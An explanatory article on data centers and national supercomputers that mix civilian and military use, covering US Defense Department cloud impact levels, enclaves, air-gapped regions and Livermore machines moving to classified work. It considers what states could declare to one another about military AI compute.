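# Mixed civilian and government use of commercial AI data centers

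## What a mixed site is and what it means to declare one

A mixed site is a data center or computing campus that serves both civilian users and military or intelligence users. Such sites are now common. The companies that sell computing to banks, shops and video services also sell it to defense ministries, and some national laboratories run open science and nuclear weapons simulations at the same site. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on large stocks of specialized chips, so researchers have begun to ask whether states could ease one another's fears about military AI by disclosing where those chips are and what they are used for. Mixed sites complicate any such scheme because a rival may know exactly where a site is without knowing whose work is done there.

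### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers for training and running AI models, plus the power supply, networking and cooling they need. Most of the calculation happens on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A few accelerators and an ordinary processor make up a server, and servers go into a rack, a metal cabinet a little over two meters tall. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Racks that produce this much heat need liquid cooling with big outdoor chillers, which are visible in satellite images and make a large AI data center hard to hide.

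Racks are grouped into pods, the largest units in which all the chips can exchange data at nearly uniform speed, and pods make up a facility. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt facility holds 8,000 racks, costs $35–60 billion to build, and performs about 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second. Epoch AI estimates one-fifth as many FLOP per second for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which needs roughly the same power. Both figures may be sound, because accelerators perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and a different choice of number format could plausibly explain the gap. People in the field measure compute, the amount of calculation available or used, in FLOP, chips, or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The number and type of chips is probably the safest of these measures for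 comparing two sites.

AI uses the machines for training and inference. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to produce an output for each query. Training a leading model occupies thousands of accelerators for months and produces a file that takes up very little physical space. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and it can account for up to 90 percent of the energy a popular model consumes over its life, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). An army can therefore run a model it never trained, on far fewer chips than the training took.

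Operators often design a site for either training or inference, but an outsider cannot easily tell which from its location. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that inference benefits from being near users, because delays matter, while training can go almost anywhere. Epoch AI considers distance less important. It estimates that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. If that is right, most inference can go almost anywhere too.

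### What armed forces rent, and why

A cloud provider owns or leases data centers and sells the use of them on demand. Its customers are called tenants, and the jobs and services they run are called workloads. Providers group their data centers into cloud regions and offer each region as a single unit. A tenant usually chooses the region, and the provider's software assigns the workload to a machine there, so the tenant may not know which building it runs in.

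The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, long maintained its own servers. WTOP's *The cloud revolution* (2026) recounts that it was difficult to get information from those servers to the people who needed it, and that a federal policy named Cloud First pushed agencies toward commercial providers. The department's main cloud contract today is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth $9 billion and split among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank. The Department of the Navy (2026), announcing its own orders under the contract, said that private infrastructure and dedicated connections improve resilience by leaving fewer single points of failure.

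With AI, money and time matter more. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year on computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and no defense ministry can match that. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the department must "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. According to Stanley, new government infrastructure takes three to five years to come online, whereas industry has capacity now. The Department of War (2026) took the same position in its January AI strategy. Companies also supply the models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements in May with eight AI companies to deploy their products on classified networks.

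Stanley also described plans to build national computing centers of 100 megawatts or more on federal land, using commercial capacity until they are ready. Some arrangements are hard to classify as either renting or building. In March, the Army picked the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for about 1,384 acres of Fort Bliss, Texas, where Carlyle would finance, build and run a commercial data center, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The military news site Task & Purpose reported that the Army gets access to computing power in exchange for the land. By late November, the Army was inviting bids for power plants and data centers on nine more bases under 25-year leases, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026).

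### Four degrees of sharing

Civilian and military work can sit closer together or further apart, and four degrees are worth separating:

- The same machines: Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on the public cloud, where tenants ordinarily draw on a common stock of servers.
- Separate machines in one building: a defense ministry rents a locked room in a commercial data center and installs its own servers there, while a bank does the same down the corridor.
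- Separate buildings on one campus: under the Fort Bliss plan, a commercial operator's data center would stand on the same base as the Army's own buildings.
- Separate sites of one company: Amazon sells ordinary cloud regions to the public and runs other regions, with no connection to outside networks, for classified American work.

Unless government and civilian customers share the same machines, a mixed site usually has a defense enclave, which is the part the provider reserves for defense or intelligence work. The enclave can be as small as a locked cabinet or as large as a building.

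The meaning of "site" changes with each arrangement on the list. When military work shares machines with other customers' work, the server itself is mixed, and a floor plan can't show where one ends and the other begins. When the military work is in a locked room, the building is mixed. On a shared campus, the statement "this site serves the armed forces" is true of the campus but may be false of most of its buildings. When a company keeps its military work at separate addresses, the company does both kinds of work, but no single place is mixed.

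The wording matters because whoever fills in a form has to decide what counts as one entry. The European Union already has such a form for energy purposes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), a data center may consist of one structure or a group of structures, but a campus that houses several data centers needs a separate report for each. Under a similar rule, a state with a sensitive building could either include the building in a larger entry or list it alone, which would leave the neighboring buildings looking purely civilian.

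People who work on checking AI agreements would prefer less mixing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that states keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might see too much, and from other computing that uses a lot of power, which would undermine any check based on a building's total electricity use. The Army's leasing program instead brings data centers and military facilities together.

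### What a declaration could contain

A declaration is a state's formal statement to other states about a site. A treaty may require it and provide for inspectors to check it. It may also be a confidence-building measure, which is a usually voluntary step that states take to show one another what they are doing and so reduce fear and miscalculation. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the diplomatic use of the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and allow observers, all voluntarily. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information. *Military confidence building measures*, a list the UN disarmament office (UNODA) keeps for states to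 use, includes exchanging information on the location of nuclear facilities, which is fairly similar to declaring a data center. For AI, Puscas found many calls for such measures in 2024 but very little discussion among states of what they would contain.

The case for trying is that states feel less pressure to break certain norms to get ahead if they can see that their peers keep to them, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues. The same argument applies to government and military data centers.

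A full declaration might look like this, for an imaginary site of 1,000 racks:

| Item | Example of an entry | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and nearest town | Capacity |
| Owner and operator | A named cloud company | Capacity |
| Power | 120 megawatts for computing equipment | Capacity |
| Number and type of chips | 72,000 accelerators of a named model | Capacity |
| Classes of user | Commercial, civilian government, defense | Use |
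| Share of use | Defense: 4 percent of last year's chip-hours | Use |

Capacity here means what the site could compute, where it is and who runs it. Use means what it does compute, and for whom. Existing declarations mostly cover capacity. The EU form applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment and requires the owner, operator, location, power, floor area and energy consumption, but not the identity or type of the customers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) exempts data centers that work exclusively for defense and civil protection, so on the natural reading a commercial building with a few military tenants must still report, and its report will look like any other. Individual entries go only to the Commission and the member state concerned, and the public sees only totals.

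States have a reason to declare only capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides declarations into ownership of compute and use of it, and judges ownership less sensitive. Its version of a use declaration would go well beyond a percentage to include model weights, training data and code, an AI company's most valuable property. The paper would allow this only through technology that lets a checker test the material without taking it away. It acknowledges that an ownership declaration could help an enemy choose targets, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and accepted that risk. The paper was written some months before Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

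A state may also be unable to declare the share of use because it may not know it. In 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Defense Department's tools did not track cloud spending across the whole department. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon wants greater visibility into cloud spending with JWCC Next overhaul* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department's chief information officer was still promising lawmakers a clearer view of that spending under the next version of its cloud contract. Spending is only a proxy for chip-hours at a particular site, which would be even harder to add up.

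### Capacity and use

The central question about mixed sites is what another state can and cannot learn about a military AI effort from a declaration that includes one. A declaration mostly describes a site's capacity, but rivals want to know about its use. Baker and colleagues call the step from finding a data center to knowing how its owner uses it "a large leap". A rival may want to learn three separate things, and an answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

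It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a data center hosts any military AI work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers it hit. Cloud providers don't publish their client lists or where they host each client, and workloads can move between regions with little interruption, so information about what a site hosts may soon be out of date.

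Another is how much compute that work gets, since even a small share can matter. One percent of a one-gigawatt site is ten megawatts, the minimum size of Stanley's planned regional computing centers, which are to adapt models for a whole military theater. A site could therefore be 99 percent civilian and still do the work of one of these centers. The extra load might not stand out, because large AI data centers typically draw only 60–80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

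The last question is what the military work can do. A rival presumably fears this most, and compute is the poorest guide to it. Stanley credits the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting and command software, with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley was defending a program before the committee that oversees it, so the number deserves some caution. The explanation offered for Maven's success is that engineers sat with analysts, learned how they worked and designed the tools around that, which has little to do with chips. Maven also shows that some of the three answers can be public without the rest. RUSI's commentary states that the system runs on Amazon's cloud, and Stanley's testimony gives some idea of what it can do, but neither gives the number of accelerators it uses or the buildings that house them.

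## How commercial clouds keep defense work apart from civilian customers

The US Defense Department grades its information by sensitivity, and the grade determines how strictly a cloud provider must separate it from other customers' data. Military files at the lowest grade may be stored on the same server as a shop's website. For classified work, the provider builds what is effectively a second cloud with its own machines. This matters for declarations because an inspector can count machines that only the armed forces use, but a shared machine has no fixed military portion to count.

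The rules are in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Defense Department's networks and decides which cloud services are safe enough for the department to use. The guide has legal force because defense purchasing regulations normally allow officials to buy cloud services only from a provider that DISA has authorized at the level the work requires (*239.7602-1 General*).

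Each authorization covers one service, not all of a company's products. DISA doesn't authorize buildings, although assessors check a building's physical security when they assess a service that runs there. The department's catalog therefore lists products, and a rival who obtained it would learn which storage or AI services may handle sensitive data but not the addresses of the buildings where they run.

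### The four impact levels

DISA calls its grades impact levels. There are four of them, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because an earlier scheme had six.

| Level | Information | Who may share the hardware | What must be physically separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk unclassified information | Anyone, including the general public | Nothing |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information and military mission data | Mainly governments and their contractors, sometimes other companies | Nothing, if software separates the tenants well enough |
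| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | Servers, storage and network, from all tenants outside the federal government (under review) |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors with Secret work | The whole infrastructure, in a facility approved for classified work |

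Defense work at Level 2 leaves the fewest signs that it is defense work. Any service with a moderate or high security approval from FedRAMP, the civilian government's program for vetting cloud services, qualifies without a written authorization from DISA, and users reach it over the ordinary internet. Little of this work would worry a rival, since Level 2 excludes data from military operations.

Level 4 permits a public cloud even for data "used in direct support of military or contingency operations". Virtualization software keeps customers apart by dividing one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. DISA asks for strong virtual separation, through encryption or access controls, and for monitoring that detects any attempt to cross it. It also requires that, if investigators seize another customer's data on the same equipment, the provider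 be able to hand it over without releasing the department's data.

A military planning tool could thus legally run on a server that also serves a civilian firm. A tenant who trains an AI model, however, usually takes whole servers, so each accelerator may have only one user at a time. The provider can still rent the same machine to a bank in the morning and an army in the afternoon, and inspecting the hardware would not reveal the switch.

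Level 6, by contrast, requires the provider to dedicate the entire infrastructure to it, including the systems that manage the servers, and run it as a closed environment. Users connect over SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information. Military and other federal agencies may still share the machines, with software separating them.

A provider needs a clearance for its facility before DISA can authorize a level 6 service, and it can't get the clearance without a contract that involves classified work. A rival that learns a provider has a level 6 service can therefore infer that a federal department signed a contract first. The equipment itself would reveal less, since DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially.

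### Does level 5 require separate machines?

The answer matters because level 5 is the lowest level open to unclassified national security systems. By law, these include systems used for intelligence work or the command and control of forces, and systems critical to military missions. The guide's two passages on this question are hard to reconcile.

The guide's general discussion permits "logical separation, and not necessarily physical separation" between the department's unclassified services and other unclassified infrastructure at levels 2, 4 and 5. Logical separation means separation by software. A page later, the specific rules for level 5 require physical separation from the public and from state and local governments, and allow only clouds reserved for federal or defense users. The two passages are consistent if the first lets the department share level 5 machines only with other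 federal agencies. The general passage doesn't state that limit, but most providers probably read it that way, and a specific rule would normally prevail over a general one.

The physical rule is the older of the two and the more settled in practice. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*, which summarizes an earlier edition of the guide, states it in nearly the same words. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* reports that a 2022 release opened higher authorization levels to services that offered physical separation, which gave providers a reason to build it.

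In a note under the level 5 rules in the January 2025 guide, DISA promised an update in a quarterly release. The update would be coordinated with the National Security Agency and based on CNSSP-32, a 2022 cloud policy from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules across the government. DISA has since issued Release 7, dated June 30, 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a compliance firm's guide to the changes, discusses new requirements for staff and facilities but doesn't mention any change to level 5 separation.

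The underlying policy, CNSSP-32, is also under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, gave the committee 90 days to identify the changes it needs, a period that ended on September 10 according to the National Law Review. The committee then has up to 90 more days to rescind or harmonize the policies it has reviewed. If it used all of the first period, the second ends on December 9. As of early December 2026, how CNSSP-32 will change still appears to be undecided.

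Level 5 work will keep running on hardware that someone could in principle count as long as the rule requiring physical separation stays. If software separation becomes sufficient, some command systems could move onto machines shared with civilian customers, and a declaration could then state only their share of use, not a number of servers.

DISA defines infrastructure as servers, storage, the network that connects them and the systems that manage them. The room that houses them counts only at level 6. Even under the stricter reading, a level 5 server may therefore stand in the same hall as civilian ones, and perhaps in the next rack. The racks may well be identical, so a visitor might not be able to tell which service each one belongs to.

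### Where the data may be held

DISA requires the department's data at every level to stay in facilities under exclusive American jurisdiction. Outside the department's own premises, that means the fifty states, the District of Columbia and outlying US territories, unless an authorizing official approves an exception. American bases abroad may qualify, depending on the agreement with the host country. Non-sensitive material may also be stored in temporary caches anywhere in the world so that web pages load faster.

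Other states can infer from the rule that a commercial cloud region in the Persian Gulf or Frankfurt should by default hold no sensitive American defense data. But the contracting officer sends notice of an exception to the provider, so a foreign government would have no obvious way to learn of it. The rule also binds only the US department's providers, so it can't be used to tell which other armed forces use the building.

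Providers must also give the government a list of every physical location where its data could be stored, and update the list as they add locations. These lists already contain the most basic fact a declaration needs, the address, so the government could assemble a first draft by collecting them from its contracts.

That draft would have gaps. The lists name places where data could be stored, and a large service may actually use far fewer. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to copy Office 365 customers' data between regions in the same country to protect against loss. The lists also cover only storage, and a site that holds an agency's files may have few of the accelerators that run its AI. A provider's billing and capacity logs would help supply the quantities that the lists lack, but companies guard those logs closely.

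A second record will come from the June memorandum, in which the White House requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year. Agencies must at least count the systems, but they do not have to list addresses or chips. A government that wanted to declare its mixed sites would have to match the inventory with the providers' lists and then find out how much computing each system used.

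### A cage that counts as military premises

The Defense Department treats some enclaves in ordinary commercial data centers as if they were on a military base, an arrangement DISA calls "virtually on-premises".

Equipment is on the department's premises in the normal sense if it is inside the fence of a base or in leased space that the department's staff control. A shipping container of servers next to a military data center qualifies. Virtually on-premises equipment is in a building that someone else controls, under someone else's security policies, but the department treats part of that building as its own premises, both on paper and in its network.

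The reason is partly technical. Traffic between a commercial cloud and the defense network normally passes through a dedicated checkpoint. Once the equipment counts as part of the defense network, the provider's own equipment can do some of the checkpoint's work. In return, the provider has to meet several conditions:

- The cloud serves only Defense Department users, and its equipment is separate from everything else in the data center.
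- The defense network reaches into the enclave, with protections at its edge.
- Staff manage the machines from a dedicated enclave, or remotely through dedicated virtual desktops.
- The machines stand in a cage, a room or, at the least, locked cabinets whose closed sides nobody can remove.
- An electronic system checks a token or a fingerprint or similar trait, and records who enters and leaves.
- The building's owner watches the outside of the space with cameras and an intrusion alarm.

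DISA also recommends, but doesn't require, that the department put its own cameras and motion sensors inside.

A visitor on an escorted tour would see a locked cage with a card reader and cameras. These are some evidence of a security-conscious tenant, but not necessarily one doing defense work, since banks rent similar cages. If the visitor could see through the mesh, the number of racks and the thickness of the power and cooling lines would give a rough idea of the computing capacity inside, though closed cabinets would make even that difficult to estimate. The visitor could not tell what jobs the machines were running.

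Over months, a tenant who rents the next cage might notice deliveries, the hours at which people come and go, or faces and badges. Intelligence services collect this sort of evidence, and it's probably better than what a single tour yields. A customer who rents virtual machines from the same provider would notice nothing.

Satellite images show a roof, chillers and a substation, which serve the whole building. Ten standard Nvidia racks hold 720 GPUs and draw a little over a megawatt. In a one-gigawatt facility, they would make up about a thousandth of the load, which is far too little to detect from above.

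The outsider who knows the most about an enclave is the building's owner, who has the camera footage and may also have the entry records. Inspectors who want to check whether an enclave exists and how large it is, without going inside, might do best to start with the owner.

Staffing could also reveal an enclave. According to InfusionPoints, Release 7 requires a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind used for Secret clearances, for provider staff with access to systems at levels 4, 5 and 6. The firm reads the requirement as covering engineers, contractors and on-call support as well as administrators. If a provider advertises for many people with such investigations near one of its data centers, that could suggest the site handles defense work. At level 4, though, those people may maintain machines that mostly serve civilians.

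Release 7 also allows escorted entry for people with no electronic access, such as cleaners, delivery workers and inspectors. "Inspectors" here presumably means safety inspectors. Admitting a foreign arms inspector would be much harder, but any visit to an enclave would probably have to rely on the same distinction between being in a room and having access to its systems.

### Regions with no outside connection

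An air-gapped region is larger than an enclave. It is a whole cloud region with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Amazon built the first one. By its own account, Amazon opened GovCloud, a region for unclassified government work, in 2011, Top Secret-East in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. It added a second Top Secret region in 2021 and a second Secret one by 2025. DISA's guide covers work only up to the Secret level, and Top Secret work follows separate rules.

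Amazon has published very little about where these regions are. According to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data*, when Amazon announced the second Top Secret region, it disclosed only that the site was over 1,000 miles from the first, which is in northern Virginia. That leaves roughly the western half of the country. The first site is also hard to identify, because northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world and a classified one can look like its neighbors.

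An air gap nonetheless makes a region easier to describe in a declaration. On a shared cloud, the armed forces' use can grow from one percent to ten without any new construction, because the provider can assign them more of the existing machines. Jobs on an air-gapped network can't move to civilian machines when the region is full, so the number of chips in the region limits how much work can be done there, and the provider has to install more to raise that limit. It could convert a civilian hall, but that takes time because it would need to cut the hall's connections, get the facility approved and find cleared staff.

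The ceiling applies to all classified work, including work that isn't military. The CIA was the first big customer for Amazon's classified cloud, through a $600 million contract that Defense One dates to almost eight years before the 2021 launch. Civilian departments also use classified systems. The White House's June memorandum orders a report on how to supply them with cloud services at the Secret and Top Secret levels, with input from the Departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

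Defense contractors complicate the count further. In June 2026, Amazon introduced Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets contractors run their own classified work in an isolated environment on the infrastructure that the Pentagon uses (PYMNTS, *AWS Spending Billions on Public Cloud and AI Efforts*, 2026). A missile manufacturer's design work there belongs to a private company but serves a military purpose. A declaration that sorts capacity into "commercial", "civilian government" and "defense" would need a rule for such work, and a state could shift a good deal of capacity between classes by choosing the rule that suited it.

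The commercial regions also don't hold all the classified work. Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* that Amazon was offering US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The credits are meant to cover the cost of moving workloads to the cloud, and PYMNTS notes that many of the agencies' workloads have yet to migrate. A declaration limited to commercial sites would miss whatever remains in the agencies' own buildings. As the work moves, declared capacity would rise even if the total stayed the same, and a rival might mistake the increase for a buildup.

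### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. It called this the first infrastructure of its kind built specifically for the government. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) describes Amazon's existing government services as run from dedicated facilities, isolated from commercial projects. At first sight, the new capacity seems ideal to declare because it is large, separate and has a stated size.

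Amazon's planned capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts covers its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions together, and the company gave no breakdown. If a tenth of it went to the two classified tiers, they would gain 130 megawatts, which is more than the 100-megawatt minimum for the national computing centers that the Pentagon wants on federal land. If nine-tenths did, they would gain nearly 1.2 gigawatts. A rival planning for the worst would presumably assume something close to the higher figure, while an American official could truthfully reply that much of the plan is for medical research.

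Amazon's own examples cover the same range, from drug discovery, energy and supply chains to the automatic detection of threats in satellite images and sensor data. The company counts more than 11,000 government agencies among its customers, and most of those agencies have nothing to do with defense. GovCloud is unclassified but can still be used for military work, a great deal of which is also unclassified.

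Progress on the plan is hard to establish. Amazon said it would break ground in 2026, but MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted at the time that the company hadn't specified locations or a detailed construction schedule. PYMNTS reported that at its Washington conference in June, Amazon announced new services, migration incentives and engineers to work alongside customers. No groundbreaking seems to have become public by late 2026, though one may have happened. Amazon is building data centers in many places, and without an address, an analyst who finds a new one in a satellite image can't tell whether it belongs to the government plan or to the company's ordinary business.

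The announcement did not give the split between the three tiers, which would have been more useful to other states than the location of every building. They could also have used it to estimate how much classified AI work the United States expects to do, which may be why it was left out.

### Other providers and other countries

Microsoft separates its customers more finely, at least for office software. It runs four versions of Office 365: one for the general public, one for governments at all levels and their contractors, a stricter one built to level 4 for federal agencies and defense firms, and one built to level 5 for the Defense Department alone. The level 5 version would be simple to list in a declaration because all its users belong to one department, but the level 4 version mixes defense firms with federal agencies of all kinds.

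In 2021, Microsoft was Amazon's only rival accredited to host Top Secret data, according to Defense One. Google and Oracle had already won places on the CIA's cloud contract by then, and both now sell air-gapped versions of their clouds to governments. Google's can run in the customer's own building, so a provider may not need a classified site of its own to supply a classified cloud.

Germany has chosen that option. In 2025, BWI, the state-owned company that runs the German armed forces' information technology, agreed to install Google's air-gapped cloud in its own data centers. The software is commercial, but civilian customers don't share the site. Because the European Union's energy reporting form exempts data centers that work exclusively for defense, operators may disclose less about a separate site like this than about a mixed one.

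Australia has followed the American model more closely. Its government announced in July 2024 that Amazon would build a Top Secret cloud for the country's defense and intelligence agencies in three data centers at undisclosed locations, due to begin operating by 2027. South Korea's defense ministry runs a Defense Integrated Data Center for the armed services. Of these three countries, South Korea's arrangement would be the simplest to declare, since the operator, the site and the main users are all military. Declaring the center would still leave out any work that the services send to commercial clouds.

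The table sets the arrangements side by side, from the most mixed to the least.

| Arrangement | Nearest civilian work | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or 4 service on a shared cloud | On the same server | An ordinary data center | Whether any defense work runs there |
| Level 5 service on separate servers | Possibly in the next rack | An ordinary data center | Which racks are separate, and how many |
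| Virtually on-premises enclave | Across a cage wall or cabinet door | An ordinary data center; on a tour, a locked space with cameras | The tenant, the number of chips and their work |
| Air-gapped commercial region | Outside the region's network, possibly in a nearby building | The region's name and a rough location; buildings and cooling, for anyone who finds the address | The exact site, and the split between military, intelligence and civilian agencies |
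| Commercial cloud software in a military data center | Off site | A defense operator's building, and the supplier's name if the contract is public | How much of the building runs AI, and for what |
| Armed forces' own data center | Off site | A military building with a known operator | The number of chips, their work, and anything sent to commercial clouds |

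## How national supercomputers serve both science and weapons programs

Governments also mix civilian and military work on computers they own. A supercomputer is a large group of servers linked closely enough to work on a single calculation, and most of the fastest ones now use accelerators, as AI data centers do. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992 and has since relied on supercomputers to simulate how its warheads would perform as they age. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, now oversees this work. The laboratories that run the simulations also study climate, disease and new materials, often on machines of the same design.

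The laboratories publish far more about these machines than cloud providers do about theirs. Anyone can look up a machine's name, speed and location, and sometimes the rules on who may log in. A rival state therefore already has something close to a declaration, and can judge how useful one is.

### Twin machines at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), in California, runs two machines with the same architecture. El Capitan does classified work, mainly for the nuclear stockpile, and the smaller Tuolumne does open science. The manufacturer HPE supplied both under one contract, according to LLNL's *Using El Capitan Systems*, so an outsider could not tell from the contract alone which hardware is for military work.

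| | El Capitan | Tuolumne |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,809 petaflops | 208 petaflops |
| Power | 29.7 megawatts | 3.4 megawatts |
| World rank | 2nd (November 2026) | 12th (November 2025) |
| Network | Classified | Unclassified |
| Users | People with a Q clearance | Laboratory staff, partner universities and other outsiders, including foreign nationals |

A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 1,000 petaflops make an exaflop. The speeds and power figures come from the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers, which lists El Capitan (TOP500, 2026) and has a separate page for Tuolumne. The speeds are results on Linpack, a test in which a machine solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers.

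An outsider can work out from the table that El Capitan has about 90 percent of the pair's combined speed. A commercial provider would be unlikely to publish such a split for one of its sites. But the pair's civilian share could be less than the remaining 10 percent, because Tuolumne doesn't serve only civilian programs. The first of the three programs LLNL lists for it is Advanced Simulation and Computing, the weapons-simulation program, which evidently has some unclassified work. El Capitan's classified work includes nonproliferation and counterterrorism as well as weapon certification, according to LLNL's annual report (2026). The laboratory also has other machines on both networks, and a third network for secret national security information.

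El Capitan and Tuolumne are on separate networks with different access rules. LLNL requires a Q clearance, the Energy Department's clearance for nuclear weapons secrets, for any account on its classified systems. Foreign nationals can get accounts on the open systems if a host at the laboratory arranges it. A foreign scientist could therefore learn a good deal about how El Capitan's hardware performs by running jobs on Tuolumne, but would learn nothing about the jobs El Capitan runs.

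El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts, about 3 percent of the load of a one-gigawatt AI facility. A country's main computer for nuclear weapons could therefore fit in a small part of a large commercial site.

### A machine that changes role

Livermore's earlier flagship, Sequoia, ran unclassified research before moving to classified work. Johnston (2013), in *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*, reports that the 96-rack machine arrived in early 2012, ranked first in the TOP500 that June, and spent its early months on unclassified research. Scientists used it to simulate turbulence, lasers striking plasma and the electrical signals of the human heart. In April 2013, NNSA announced that Sequoia had completed its move to classified computing and was now used only for the weapons-simulation program. The heart project continued on Vulcan, an unclassified machine with a quarter of Sequoia's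 speed.

The open phase let the laboratory and IBM, which built Sequoia, find and fix faults before the weapons work began. Some of the early research was also useful to the weapons program. One project examined the electronic structure of heavy metals, which Johnston says is of interest to stockpile stewardship, the program that maintains the warheads without testing them.

Suppose that in January 2013 the United States had declared Sequoia to other states, listing its location, operator, power, chips and class of user. By May the first four entries would still have been correct, but the last, "unclassified research", would have been false. The change required no construction or new chips. Satellite images would have shown the same building and chillers, and the power draw probably changed little, because laboratories try to keep such expensive machines busy whoever the users are. Other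 states would have learned of the change because NNSA announced it, but they could not have discovered it by checking the other four entries.

El Capitan went through the same change in 2025. LLNL says it planned to run at least three unclassified programs on the machine before certifying it for the classified network. The machine also ran a prize-winning tsunami warning project. LLNL (2025) told users in a presentation that the move would start on March 17, that one file system would start empty, and that they should plan for the loss of their data. Staff would then check that the machine still worked. An inspector in the building that week might have noticed some of this, but it would not have been visible in satellite images.

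The move did not show in the public ranking either. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot* reported El Capitan in first place again in June 2025. The laboratory later improved its published score from 1.742 exaflops, the speed given in July 2025 slides (LLNL, 2025), to the current 1.809. A state can evidently keep publishing a machine's speed after the machine starts secret work.

Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, also moved to a secure network in 2025. HPE, which built Venado, says it was initially designated for unclassified research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) credits Venado's first year with advances in materials, disease treatment and energy grid resilience, and adds that "the plan was always to move the machine to a secure network". Researchers now use it to study subjects such as the aging of plutonium.

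In 2024, a declaration of Venado's current use would have been true but misleading, because the laboratory already knew that the use would change. An entry for planned use would have solved that problem, but it would also have revealed military capacity to rivals in advance.

Each of the three machines went from open to classified work within about a year and a half of its installation. A rival could therefore reasonably assume that a large new machine at an American weapons laboratory will end up doing classified work, unless the laboratory has said the machine will stay open.

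### China's national supercomputing centers

China's national supercomputing centers serve scientists and companies. According to the United States, they also serve military programs. If so, civilian and military users share a center, and possibly a machine, and outsiders have no published rule for distinguishing civilian work from military work.

The United States made its allegations in two rounds. In 2015 the US Commerce Department put four facilities linked to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters can't supply with American goods without a license. The department said it believed that Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A were being used for nuclear explosive activities, a legal category that covers weapons research as well as production. In April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity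 List* (2021) added centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip designers.

The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, made the same allegation against all seven, that they support China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", a reader can't tell whether the Jinan center, for example, simulated warheads or did much more routine work for the armed forces. Officials can list an organization if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved, or may become involved, in activities against American interests. The notice doesn't include those facts. The committee that decides can add an entry by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so an organization could easily stay listed after the evidence against it is out of date.

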